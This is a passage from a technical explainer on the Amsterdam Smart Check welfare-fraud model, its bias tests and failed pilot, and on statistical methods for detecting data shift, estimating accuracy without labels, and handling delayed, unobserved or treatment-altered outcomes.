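| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |
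| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch national than a Dutch one. However, its precision was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of their flags were wrong. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

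The table implies that 47% of the Dutch nationals and 60% of the others were worth investigating. These rates resemble those in the past investigations rather than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse does not say which dataset the percentages come from, but it gives the same 30% gap in its account of the 2021–2022 trial. The city may therefore have tested fairness on people who were much more likely to have a problem than the applicants in the live pilot.

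### Reweighting by nationality

To remove the bias against migrants, the developers reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases they did the reverse.

A common version of this method chooses weights that make the label unrelated to nationality. Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, of which 47 and 60 are worth investigating, an average of 53.5. Each Western case worth investigating then counts as 53.5/47 = 1.14 cases, and each non-Western one as 53.5/60 = 0.89. After similar adjustments to the other cases, 53.5% of each group's weighted cases are worth investigating. Nationality is not an input to the model, but inputs correlated with it now have less influence on the score.

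In tests, the correction nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the developers had intended. The difference between men and women, which they had not tried to correct, persisted. The difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals widened. Full-time parents already had a higher false-alarm rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened.

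Lighthouse describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. No model can then equalise all the measures Lighthouse considers, but it can equalise some of them together. If a model flags 30% of each group, and 10% of each group is flagged wrongly, the two groups have equal flagged shares, false positive shares and precision. However, the model finds a smaller share of the problems in the group that has more of them.

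The city's internal tests also suggested that the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it started in April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
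|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse says the pilot's false positive share was "substantially higher" for Dutch nationals but gives no percentage. The model also failed at its main purpose, since the number of investigations rose and its precision was about the same as that of caseworkers.

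According to the Pulitzer Center article, caseworkers screened the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced them. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants were different.

### How much the base rate explains

Among past investigations, about half of which were worth carrying out, a score of 0.56 may have meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. If the true rate among applicants is 7% and only the base rate differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. A score of 0.56 has odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The base-rate correction multiplies these odds by 0.07/0.93, which gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. An applicant would need a score of about 0.94 to have a 56% chance.

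The 7% figure is the share of people whom caseworkers flagged, so it is only a proxy for the true rate. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included benefit recipients, estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that base rate, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of about 4%.

Given the hit and false-alarm rates in the earlier table and a base rate of 7%, the original model would flag 27% of Dutch nationals, with a precision of 11%, and 45% of non-Dutch nationals, with a precision of 9%. Caseworkers had flagged about 7% of claimants, so a large increase in investigations would be unsurprising.

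Lighthouse concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but precision also depends on how well the model ranks people. In the earlier table, a flag multiplies the odds that a case is worth investigating by only 1.7 for Dutch nationals and 1.35 for non-Dutch nationals. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUCs are about 0.64 and 0.61. Flagging only the top 7% of Dutch nationals would then give a precision of about 15%.

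The pilot's precision was probably higher than one in ten. It was about the same as the caseworkers', and the city said "more than half" of their investigations were unsuccessful, which would be an odd description if nine in ten had found nothing. Either problems were more common than 7%, or the model ranked ordinary applicants better than people already under suspicion. A change in the base rate from the training data is therefore too simple an explanation on its own.

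A lower base rate also can't explain the reversal by nationality. In the tests, the reweighted model had about the same false positive share, (1 − π)f, for Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. If their base rates were 47% and 60%, as in the earlier table, the false-alarm rate must have been 0.53/0.40, or about 1.3 times, as high for non-Dutch nationals. When only 7% of each group has a problem, 1 − π is 0.93 for both, so the false positive shares differ by the same factor as the false-alarm rates. Non-Dutch nationals would then again be about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but in the pilot Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

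A higher cut-off would have reduced wrong flags in both groups and might have narrowed or widened the gap between them. But if the cut-off was 0.56 in both the tests and the pilot, the cut-off can't explain why the same model produced different patterns in the two.

### Why the pattern may have reversed

The correction may have gone too far in the pilot, since reweighting made the model less likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality. The reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equally in tests, so any overcorrection occurred only with the pilot's applicants. This is plausible because the developers had chosen the weights to cancel a pattern among people already under suspicion, and that pattern may have been weaker or absent among ordinary applicants. Overcorrection explains the change in gender bias less well, because the developers had not adjusted for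 gender and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged more men in tests.

The applicants may have changed between the earlier trial, which covered eleven months during the pandemic, and the pilot, which covered a single summer. The false positive share is calculated separately for each group, so a rise in the number of Dutch applicants would not affect it by itself. The mix of people within a group would have to change, for example if more Dutch applicants had received benefits before but had filled in their forms correctly. Comparing the 15 inputs in the two periods would show whether the mix had changed.

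Staff may also have judged cases differently once investigations had consequences, which would be a measurement shift in the outcome. In the trial, experts rechecked applications with nothing at stake for the applicant. In the pilot, employees had to decide whether to open a real investigation, which could turn up facts that were missing from the file. Even small differences in how they judged women and men would create a gap in wrongful flags. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. If staff confirm 100 flags in each group, women and men are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. If they confirm 90 of the women's flags and 110 of the men's, women are 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

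The caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in their earlier work, which gives some support to the last two explanations. Because the model and the caseworkers chose cases differently, the shared pattern may come from something they have in common, such as the applicants or the staff who decide whether a flag was right.

Chance could also account for some of the result. If the 1,600 applications came equally from men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% confidence interval for women would run from 8% less likely to 61% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 20%, the interval would run from 1% to 47% more likely. Lighthouse also compared applicants in eight ways, which raises the odds that at least one gap would appear by chance.

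Running the original model on the pilot's applications would help separate the effect of reweighting from the effect of new data. But the pilot produced outcomes mainly for people flagged by the reweighted model, so nobody would know whether the original model was right about many of the people it alone flagged. The gender gap may be due to chance alone. For nationality, a plausible cause is that the correction was fitted to suspects and then applied to everyone, but the published results can't confirm this.

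### What the city concluded

When the city reran its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce the original split of records into training and test sets. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, though they supported the same conclusions. If the new split put some cases the model had been trained on into the test set, the model would look more accurate than it was.

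The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives conflicts with Lighthouse's findings, because more investigations with the same precision mean more false positives. False positives may have been counted at different stages in the two accounts. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation began, so the number of flags could have risen while the number of needless full investigations fell.

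The project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the council agreed the following April. Caseworkers took over screening again, although the city had found bias in their decisions. The month before Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, the city's executive had agreed with its auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, in a letter titled *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

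In 2024 the city announced another pilot in a letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. It planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicious signs, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks would also supply outcomes for people whom nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked. But if 3% of applications have a serious problem, 1,000 random checks would subject 970 people to a needless check and find only about 30 cases, too few to fit a reliable model with 15 inputs.

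## Detecting a shift before outcomes are known

Amsterdam learned whether a flag was right only after staff had examined the application, and many organisations wait much longer. A lender that predicts default within two years has to wait two years to check its predictions, and checking predictions of arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 takes eight years. Until then, staff can monitor only the inputs, the scores and the flags.

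Most monitoring methods compare the people the model has scored recently with a reference group, such as the people in the training data. Some newer methods also estimate the model's current accuracy, but they rely on assumptions that the new data can't confirm.

### The population stability index

The most common measure in lending is the population stability index, or PSI. Staff divide the scores, or the values of one input, into k bands. If band j held a share qⱼ of the reference group and holds a share pⱼ of recent people, then

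PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where log is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share has stayed the same and a positive amount if it has changed in either direction. By a rule of thumb that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, trace to a textbook by Lewis, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one.

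Suppose that three score bands change as follows:

| Score band | Reference group | Recent people | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × log(0.50/0.60) = 0.018 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × log(0.20/0.10) = 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.088 |

The PSI is about 0.09, which is too low to trigger a warning under the rule of thumb. But if staff act on everyone in the high band, their workload has doubled.

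Other measures lead to a different conclusion from the same numbers. Du Pisanie and Visagie earlier proposed measuring the largest relative change in any band, which is 100% here. The overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band, is 90%. Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest an effect size, which divides the change in each band by √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)) and averages the results with weights qⱼ. It is 0.16 here, above their suggested warning level of 0.1. An organisation that acts on one band should therefore watch that band directly, whatever the value of the overall index.

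The rule of thumb also takes no account of how many people there are. For small changes, log(pⱼ/qⱼ) is close to (pⱼ − qⱼ)/qⱼ, so

PSI ≈ Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ

The population stability index (PSI) multiplied by m, the number of recent people, is approximately the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far counts differ from expected counts. If nothing has changed and the reference group is large, this statistic averages k − 1, where k is the number of score bands, so chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/m. With ten bands, that is 0.18 for 50 people and 0.0009 for 10,000. The usual warning levels are therefore too sensitive for a small clinic, while at a large bank a real change could produce a PSI far below them.

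*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports how often the population stability index (PSI) raises false alarms on small batches. Singh used the Adult Income data, which record 14 facts about each of about 30,000 people, and drew a random batch from them every day for 30 days. Because every batch came from the same data, every alarm was false. With ten bands and a warning level of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when the batch contained 50 people, on 29 days with 100 people, on 12 with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200.

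Another difficulty is that the PSI is infinite if a band contains people in one period and nobody in the other. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed log 2 but responds less to changes.

### Tests for a difference between two samples

A two-sample test accounts for the number of people. It produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same population. Staff usually treat a p-value below 5% as a sign of a shift.

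The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one quantity at a time. Let F(z) be the share of people whose value is z or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

D = maximum over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In the example above, 60% of the reference group and 50% of recent people are in the low band. For the low and middle bands combined, the figures are 90% and 80%. Both gaps are 10 percentage points, so D is 0.10. If the reference group is very large and there are m recent people, chance produces a gap above 1.36/√m less than 5% of the time. A gap of 0.10 therefore counts as a shift once there are about 185 recent people. The test needs values with a natural order. For categories without one, such as whether someone applied online or at a branch, analysts can use a chi-squared test.

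Testing each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of all applicants are under 30 and half have children. At first most of the parents are over 30, and later most are under 30. Both shares are still half, but the mix of age and parenthood among applicants has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all inputs together. It starts from a measure of similarity between two people, often exp(−distance²/σ), where distance summarises how far apart their inputs are and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Then

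MMD² = average similarity between two old people + average similarity between two new people − 2 × average similarity between an old and a new person

If the groups come from the same population, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, analysts shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

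Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones:

1. Label every old record 0 and every new record 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Train the classifier on half of the records.
3. Use it to guess the labels of the other half.
4. Check whether it does better than a coin toss.

With 1,000 records in the second half, random guessing gets between 469 and 531 right about 95% of the time, so 560 correct guesses would indicate a shift. Analysts can then examine which inputs most affected the classifier's predictions, and which new people it gave the highest probability of being new.

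In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early and influential comparison of these tests. They took a collection of handwritten digits and a collection of photographs, added noise, rotated images or removed examples of one class, and counted how often each test detected the change.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw inputs | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
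| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on raw inputs | 14% | 28% | 55% | not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the model's outputs worked best, which is useful for organisations that already store scores. However, the image models gave ten probabilities for each picture, one per class, while a risk model usually gives only one number, so the tests may work less well on risk scores. Removing images of one class, a base-rate shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The tests on outputs detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

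The methods may rank differently on records about people. When Singh shifted the recorded ages in the Adult Income data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of days, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none. Only one of the 14 inputs had changed, and a measure that combines all of them can dilute such a change.

### A control chart on the flagged share

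Factories have long used control charts to decide whether a variation in output is more than chance, and hospitals now use them too. For a model with a fixed cut-off, the simplest chart plots the flagged share each day. If the usual share is p and staff score m people a day, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

For a clinic that scores 500 people a day and usually flags 10% of them, the limits are 6% and 14%. If nothing has changed, the daily share flagged falls outside these limits by chance about once a year. By this formula, the pooled alerts in the 24-hospital sepsis study would have crossed the upper limit about a week after the first COVID-19 case. If the number of places is fixed, staff can instead chart the lowest score among the people who get a place.

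A chart of single days is slow to reveal small changes. If the clinic's true flagged share rises to 11.5%, a day above 14% comes along only about once in 26 days. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead:

C today = the larger of 0 and (C yesterday + flagged share today − p − allowance)

The allowance, here 0.7 percentage points, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. With an alarm level of 6.7 points, the chart would detect the rise after about nine days on average. Guan and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 detection from audio recordings that applied the same idea to the MMD. The study added up MMD values over sliding windows of data to find a lasting change.

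The limits assume that people's flags are independent. Hospital patients often stay for several days, and an outbreak affects many people at once, so the share of people flagged varies more than the formula implies. Limits based on the variation in past months are safer.

### Large samples, many tests and seasons

With enough data, a test detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers were 50% men when it built its model and are 50.5% men now. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, and the bank would conclude that the population has changed, although the effect size is only 0.01. A p-value shows whether chance could explain a difference, and the bank still has to judge how large a difference would affect its decisions.

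Testing many inputs also creates false alarms. If staff test 20 unrelated inputs at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an input triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but a daily check would still produce about 18 false alarms a year. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect.

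Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables show the same counts of false alarms with and without it. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, both versions raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. A single uncorrected test would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so the experiment probably combined the 14 inputs in a way that already made alarms rare. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for or against the correction.

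Many populations also change on a regular schedule. Suppose a hospital with 500 patients flags 9% of them on weekdays and 13% at weekends, when few people come in for planned operations. A chart with one central line would raise a false alarm on about one weekend day in five. If the weekday share rose to 13%, the chart would not signal the change on most days, because its limits allow for weekends. A separate line for each day of the week solves both problems. For yearly patterns, such as winter illness, staff can compare each month with the same month in earlier years, if those years were normal.

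Choosing a recent reference period, such as the previous month, also reduces seasonal alarms, but it can hide slow changes that a fixed reference group would reveal. If the flagged share rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, neighbouring months look similar, yet the share goes from 10% to 20% in less than three years.

### Shifts that do no harm

These methods measure how much the data have changed, which is a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model to recognise objects photographed from one half of a circle of angles, then tested it on the same objects photographed from the other half. The methods detected the difference easily, but the model was no less accurate.

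Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients on general medical wards would die within 14 days. They tested it on records from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, but several standard tests for shifts raised alarms. A hospital that retrained the model after every alarm would have spent money for little or no benefit, and staff who see many pointless alarms tend to stop responding to them.

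Whether a shift is harmless depends on how staff use the scores. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) used ten datasets and a general-purpose model for tabular data to test a detector that monitors only inputs. The detector caught base-rate shifts at least 92% of the time on seven of the datasets, although those shifts hardly changed accuracy, the share of people whose outcome the model predicts correctly. But a base-rate shift can greatly change precision, which fell from 47% to 30% in the earlier worked example, so the alarm would have been useful to an office that investigates everyone it flags.

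Base-rate shifts can also be hard to see. The flagged share is πh + (1 − π)f, so when the base rate π changes and the hit rate h and false-alarm rate f do not,

change in flagged share = change in π × (h − f)

In the worked example, the base rate fell by 5 percentage points and h − f was 0.35, so the flagged share fell by only 1.75 points. If a model barely separates people with the outcome from people without it, h − f is close to zero and the flagged share hardly changes. The detector in *When to Trust a PFN* missed base-rate shifts in data on bank marketing and on hospital readmission of diabetes patients because people with and without the outcome had very similar inputs.

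### Why inputs cannot reveal a concept shift

In a pure concept shift, the risk P(Y | X) changes while the distribution of the inputs X stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof that no monitor of inputs can detect this. If the distribution of X is unchanged, so is the distribution of any quantity T(X) that staff compute from the inputs, such as the PSI, an MMD or the output of a neural network. The model's scores and the flags based on them are also functions of X, so their distributions stay the same too, and staff would see alarms exactly as often as they would without the shift.

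Suppose a model scores 1,000 people using one input. Half have a low value and a 10% risk, and half have a high value and a 40% risk. Staff flag the 500 people with high values.

| | Original risks | Risks swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for people with low values | 10% | 40% |
| Risk for people with high values | 40% | 10% |
| People flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.30 |

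In the right-hand column the model ranks people worse than guessing would, but the inputs, scores and flags are identical in both columns. More data or a better detector would not reveal the shift before outcomes are known, because the columns differ only in their outcomes.

Experiments are consistent with the proof. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, pure concept shift left every monitored quantity exactly unchanged in two kinds of risk decision. In *When to Trust a PFN*, it severely reduced the model's accuracy, but the alarm rate was the same as without a shift.

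Real concept shifts often come with some change in the inputs, so monitoring the inputs may reveal that something has happened. But the change in inputs can be misleading about whether outcomes will rise or fall. In Chicago, the younger cohort's childhood circumstances suggested at least as many arrests as before, but the number fell by about half.

A steady number of alerts can also hide smaller problems. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on earlier records from two German hospitals and tested them on later records, up to 2021. They found no surge in alerts during COVID-19 and no significant change in the AUC from year to year, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. The shift did not measurably reduce the models' usefulness for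 decisions. Delirium and sepsis each affected less than 2.5% of cases, so the yearly calibration curves could also have moved by chance.

### Estimating accuracy from scores

An alarm does not show how many more mistakes a model is making. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that nobody can estimate this increase from new inputs without further assumptions. Methods for estimating it differ mainly in which assumption they make.

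The simplest way to estimate a model's performance before outcomes are known is to assume that its scores are still calibrated. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 people, with an average score of 0.45, and the other 900 have an average score of 0.05. If the scores are right, 45 of the flagged people and 45 of the others will have the outcome. Expected precision is then 45%, the expected hit rate is 45/90, or 50%, and expected accuracy is (45 + 855)/1,000, or 90%. But if a concept shift halves everyone's risk, the estimated precision stays at 45%, because it is calculated only from the scores, which may no longer be reliable.

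Importance weighting drops the need for calibrated scores. It starts from old records with known outcomes and counts each one more or less heavily so that together they resemble the new people. The weight for a person with inputs x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Analysts can estimate a model's accuracy on new people before their outcomes are known by weighting the old records to match the new population. If people under 30 made up 20% of the old records and make up 40% of the new ones, each old record of a person under 30 counts double, and every other old record counts 0.75 times. If the model was right for 70% of people under 30 and 90% of the others, its accuracy was 86% on the old records and is estimated at 82% on the new people. With many inputs, analysts calculate the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish old records from new ones. The estimate relies on the change being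 a covariate shift, meaning that people with the same inputs have the same risk as before. The method fails for kinds of people who are missing from the old records.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas in a method called PAPE. The method weights the old records to resemble those of the new people, recalibrates the scores on the weighted records, and then estimates performance from the recalibrated scores. The model's original scores don't change, so the method doesn't affect any decisions.

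They tested it on US census data from all 50 states, with five prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a high income or a job. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods to data from 2016, and estimated performance on groups of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After removing unsuitable cases, they had 959 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the average error in units of the random variation between samples of 2,000 people. F1 combines precision and the hit rate.

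| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Count people whose scores pass a confidence threshold | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Scores recalibrated on unweighted old records | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Random variation alone would cause an error of about 0.8, so the best methods come close to that minimum. PAPE is only slightly better than the two simpler methods it builds on, though Białek and colleagues found that its advantage grew when performance had changed a lot. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. The confidence-threshold method was designed to estimate accuracy, and its estimates of the AUC were worse than assuming no change.

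The census results also come from a short and fairly calm period, so they give little information about how the methods would perform in something like the 2008 housing crisis, when the risk changed for borrowers with the same recorded inputs. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) simulated only covariate shifts, and even for those the best method depended heavily on the case.

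### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the old data equally well and still make different predictions for unfamiliar people. If they begin to disagree more often, the new people may be of a kind about which the old data contain little information. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor called D3M on this idea:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer describes a range of plausible models instead of a single one.
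2. Draw many versions from that range, and measure how often each disagrees with the main model on a sample of old records.
3. Record the highest rate of disagreement, and repeat with other samples of old records to see how much it varies.
4. Do the same with new records, and raise an alarm if the highest rate is above, for example, 95% of the earlier ones.

The method assumes that harmful shifts bring in people on whom plausible models disagree. It can't detect a pure concept shift, because disagreement is also calculated from the inputs alone, and all the models could agree on a prediction that is no longer right.

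D3M raised few alarms on the hospital records in which performance hardly changed. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of older patients, performance fell clearly, and D3M and the standard tests all detected the change. D3M was less reliable on heart-disease data from different hospitals. With 50 new patients, it detected the harmful shift 69% of the time on average, but results varied widely between runs, and a classifier trained to tell earlier patients from new ones detected it 98% of the time. With 10 new patients, D3M detected it 38% of the time and the classifier 15%.

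### When the records have changed and the people have not

Even a correct alarm doesn't show whether the people or the records have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing. Every file now shows an extra enquiry, so a model that counts recent enquiries gives people worse scores, although nobody has become a greater risk. The PSI would be the same if people really had applied for more credit.

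The difference also matters for accuracy estimates. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one simulation, the mix of subscribers shifted towards less active ones. In another, a software fault set the recorded activity of half the subscribers to zero, much like the false zeros in Allegheny County. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 without using the new outcomes.

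| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active subscribers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| False zeros in the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats subscribers with false zeros as truly inactive, and therefore as more likely to leave. Optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones, assumes instead that only the recorded values have changed, not the outcomes. Each method worked well for one cause of the shift but did worse than assuming no change for the other.

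Leest and colleagues propose using the software's own logs to separate the two. If analysts find in the logs that a step failed for half of the records, they can introduce the same fault into old records with known outcomes. They can then weight those records to match the new people, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and measure how well the model performs. On loans from the US company LendingClub with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated AUC was 0.012 with this method, 0.021 with importance weighting, and 0.028 when assuming no change. However, the method's estimate of F1 on the same loans was slightly worse than assuming no change.

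These tests favoured the method because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and knew where they were. An ordinary log would not have recorded the change in student-loan reporting. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight of a twelve-week simulation for the music service, when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. The outcomes that revealed the drop took 37 days to arrive.

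## Checking a ranking against outcomes and finding the cause of a decline

Tests on inputs can't reveal a pure concept shift, so an organisation has to compare the model's scores with what happened to people. This comparison can mislead because outcomes arrive late, some are never observed, and staff may have changed others by acting on the score. An organisation that overlooks these problems may discard a model that works or keep one that does harm.

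### Late outcomes

A college that predicts whether new students will return for a second year has to wait a year to find out. A lender may have to wait two years, and by the time it discovers a decline in its model's performance, it has used the model to issue two more years of loans.

The outcomes recorded so far are not a fair sample of all the outcomes that will occur. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers will default within two years, 20 of them in the first six months. After six months the recorded default rate is 2%, so a model that correctly predicted 10% seems to overstate the risk fivefold. The lender can avoid this mistake by comparing new loans with earlier loans at the same age. If 2% of the earlier loans had also defaulted by six months, there is no sign of a change. But the comparison assumes that the timing of defaults is stable. If 40 borrowers default in the first six months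 and the two-year total is still 100, the lender will see twice the usual early defaults and wrongly expect a total of 200.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Banks never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that evaluating a model on a bank's records therefore measures its error only among the applicants the bank accepted. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that a child protection agency observes some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only if staff decided to investigate the report.

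Selective labels can make a ranking seem to get worse when only the decision rule has changed. Suppose 400 people apply for loans, 100 in each of four score bands, with default risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The AUC among all 400 is 0.74. If the lender refuses the riskiest band, it can calculate the AUC only for the other 300 applicants, which is 0.66. If it later refuses the next band as well, the AUC drops to 0.59. The model ranks applicants as well as before, but the lender no longer sees outcomes for the applicants who were easiest to tell apart from the rest.

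A common correction gives more weight to people whose outcomes were unlikely to be recorded. If doctors test one in four patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts as four. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines this correction with importance weighting to estimate how a model will perform in a new population before anyone uses it there. On US intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the truth than those of methods that corrected only for unrecorded outcomes or only for the change in population.

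The method assumes that whether someone's outcome is recorded depends only on the recorded inputs, and that every kind of person has some chance of having it recorded. Importance weighting also requires that the link between inputs and outcome be stable and that no kind of person be missing from the old records. Ulichney and Coston note that the assumptions about what determines recording and about a stable link can't be tested directly with the data.

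A strict cut-off breaks the requirement that everyone has some chance of having their outcome observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a case where the decision-maker sees an outcome only if the model's score reaches the cut-off, so there are no outcomes below it to give extra weight to. A bank in this position would have to approve a few low-scoring applicants at random to learn how they repay.

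### When treatment makes an accurate model look wrong

Performativity is a different problem, because the outcome is visible but the decision based on the score has changed it. In a hypothetical hospital, a model correctly predicts the risk of a complication for 1,000 patients. Doctors treat the 100 patients with the highest scores, and the treatment prevents four-fifths of their complications.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Complications if nobody is treated | Complications if doctors treat the top group |
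|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 100 |

The treatment prevents 40 complications, but every measure of the model's performance gets worse. Precision among the flagged patients falls from 50% to 10%, and the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.65. The ratio of observed to expected complications falls from 1 to 0.71, so the model seems to overstate risk.

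A model refitted to these records would assign the sickest patients a 10% risk and rank them below the middle group. If doctors then stopped treating the sickest patients, the 40 complications would return. *Ground(less) Truth* cites research showing that models fitted to such records underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to help.

### When the AUC rises and patients do worse

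*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It selects those likely to survive longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

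Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive that long with treatment and 20 without. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.65. When it follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.75 because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

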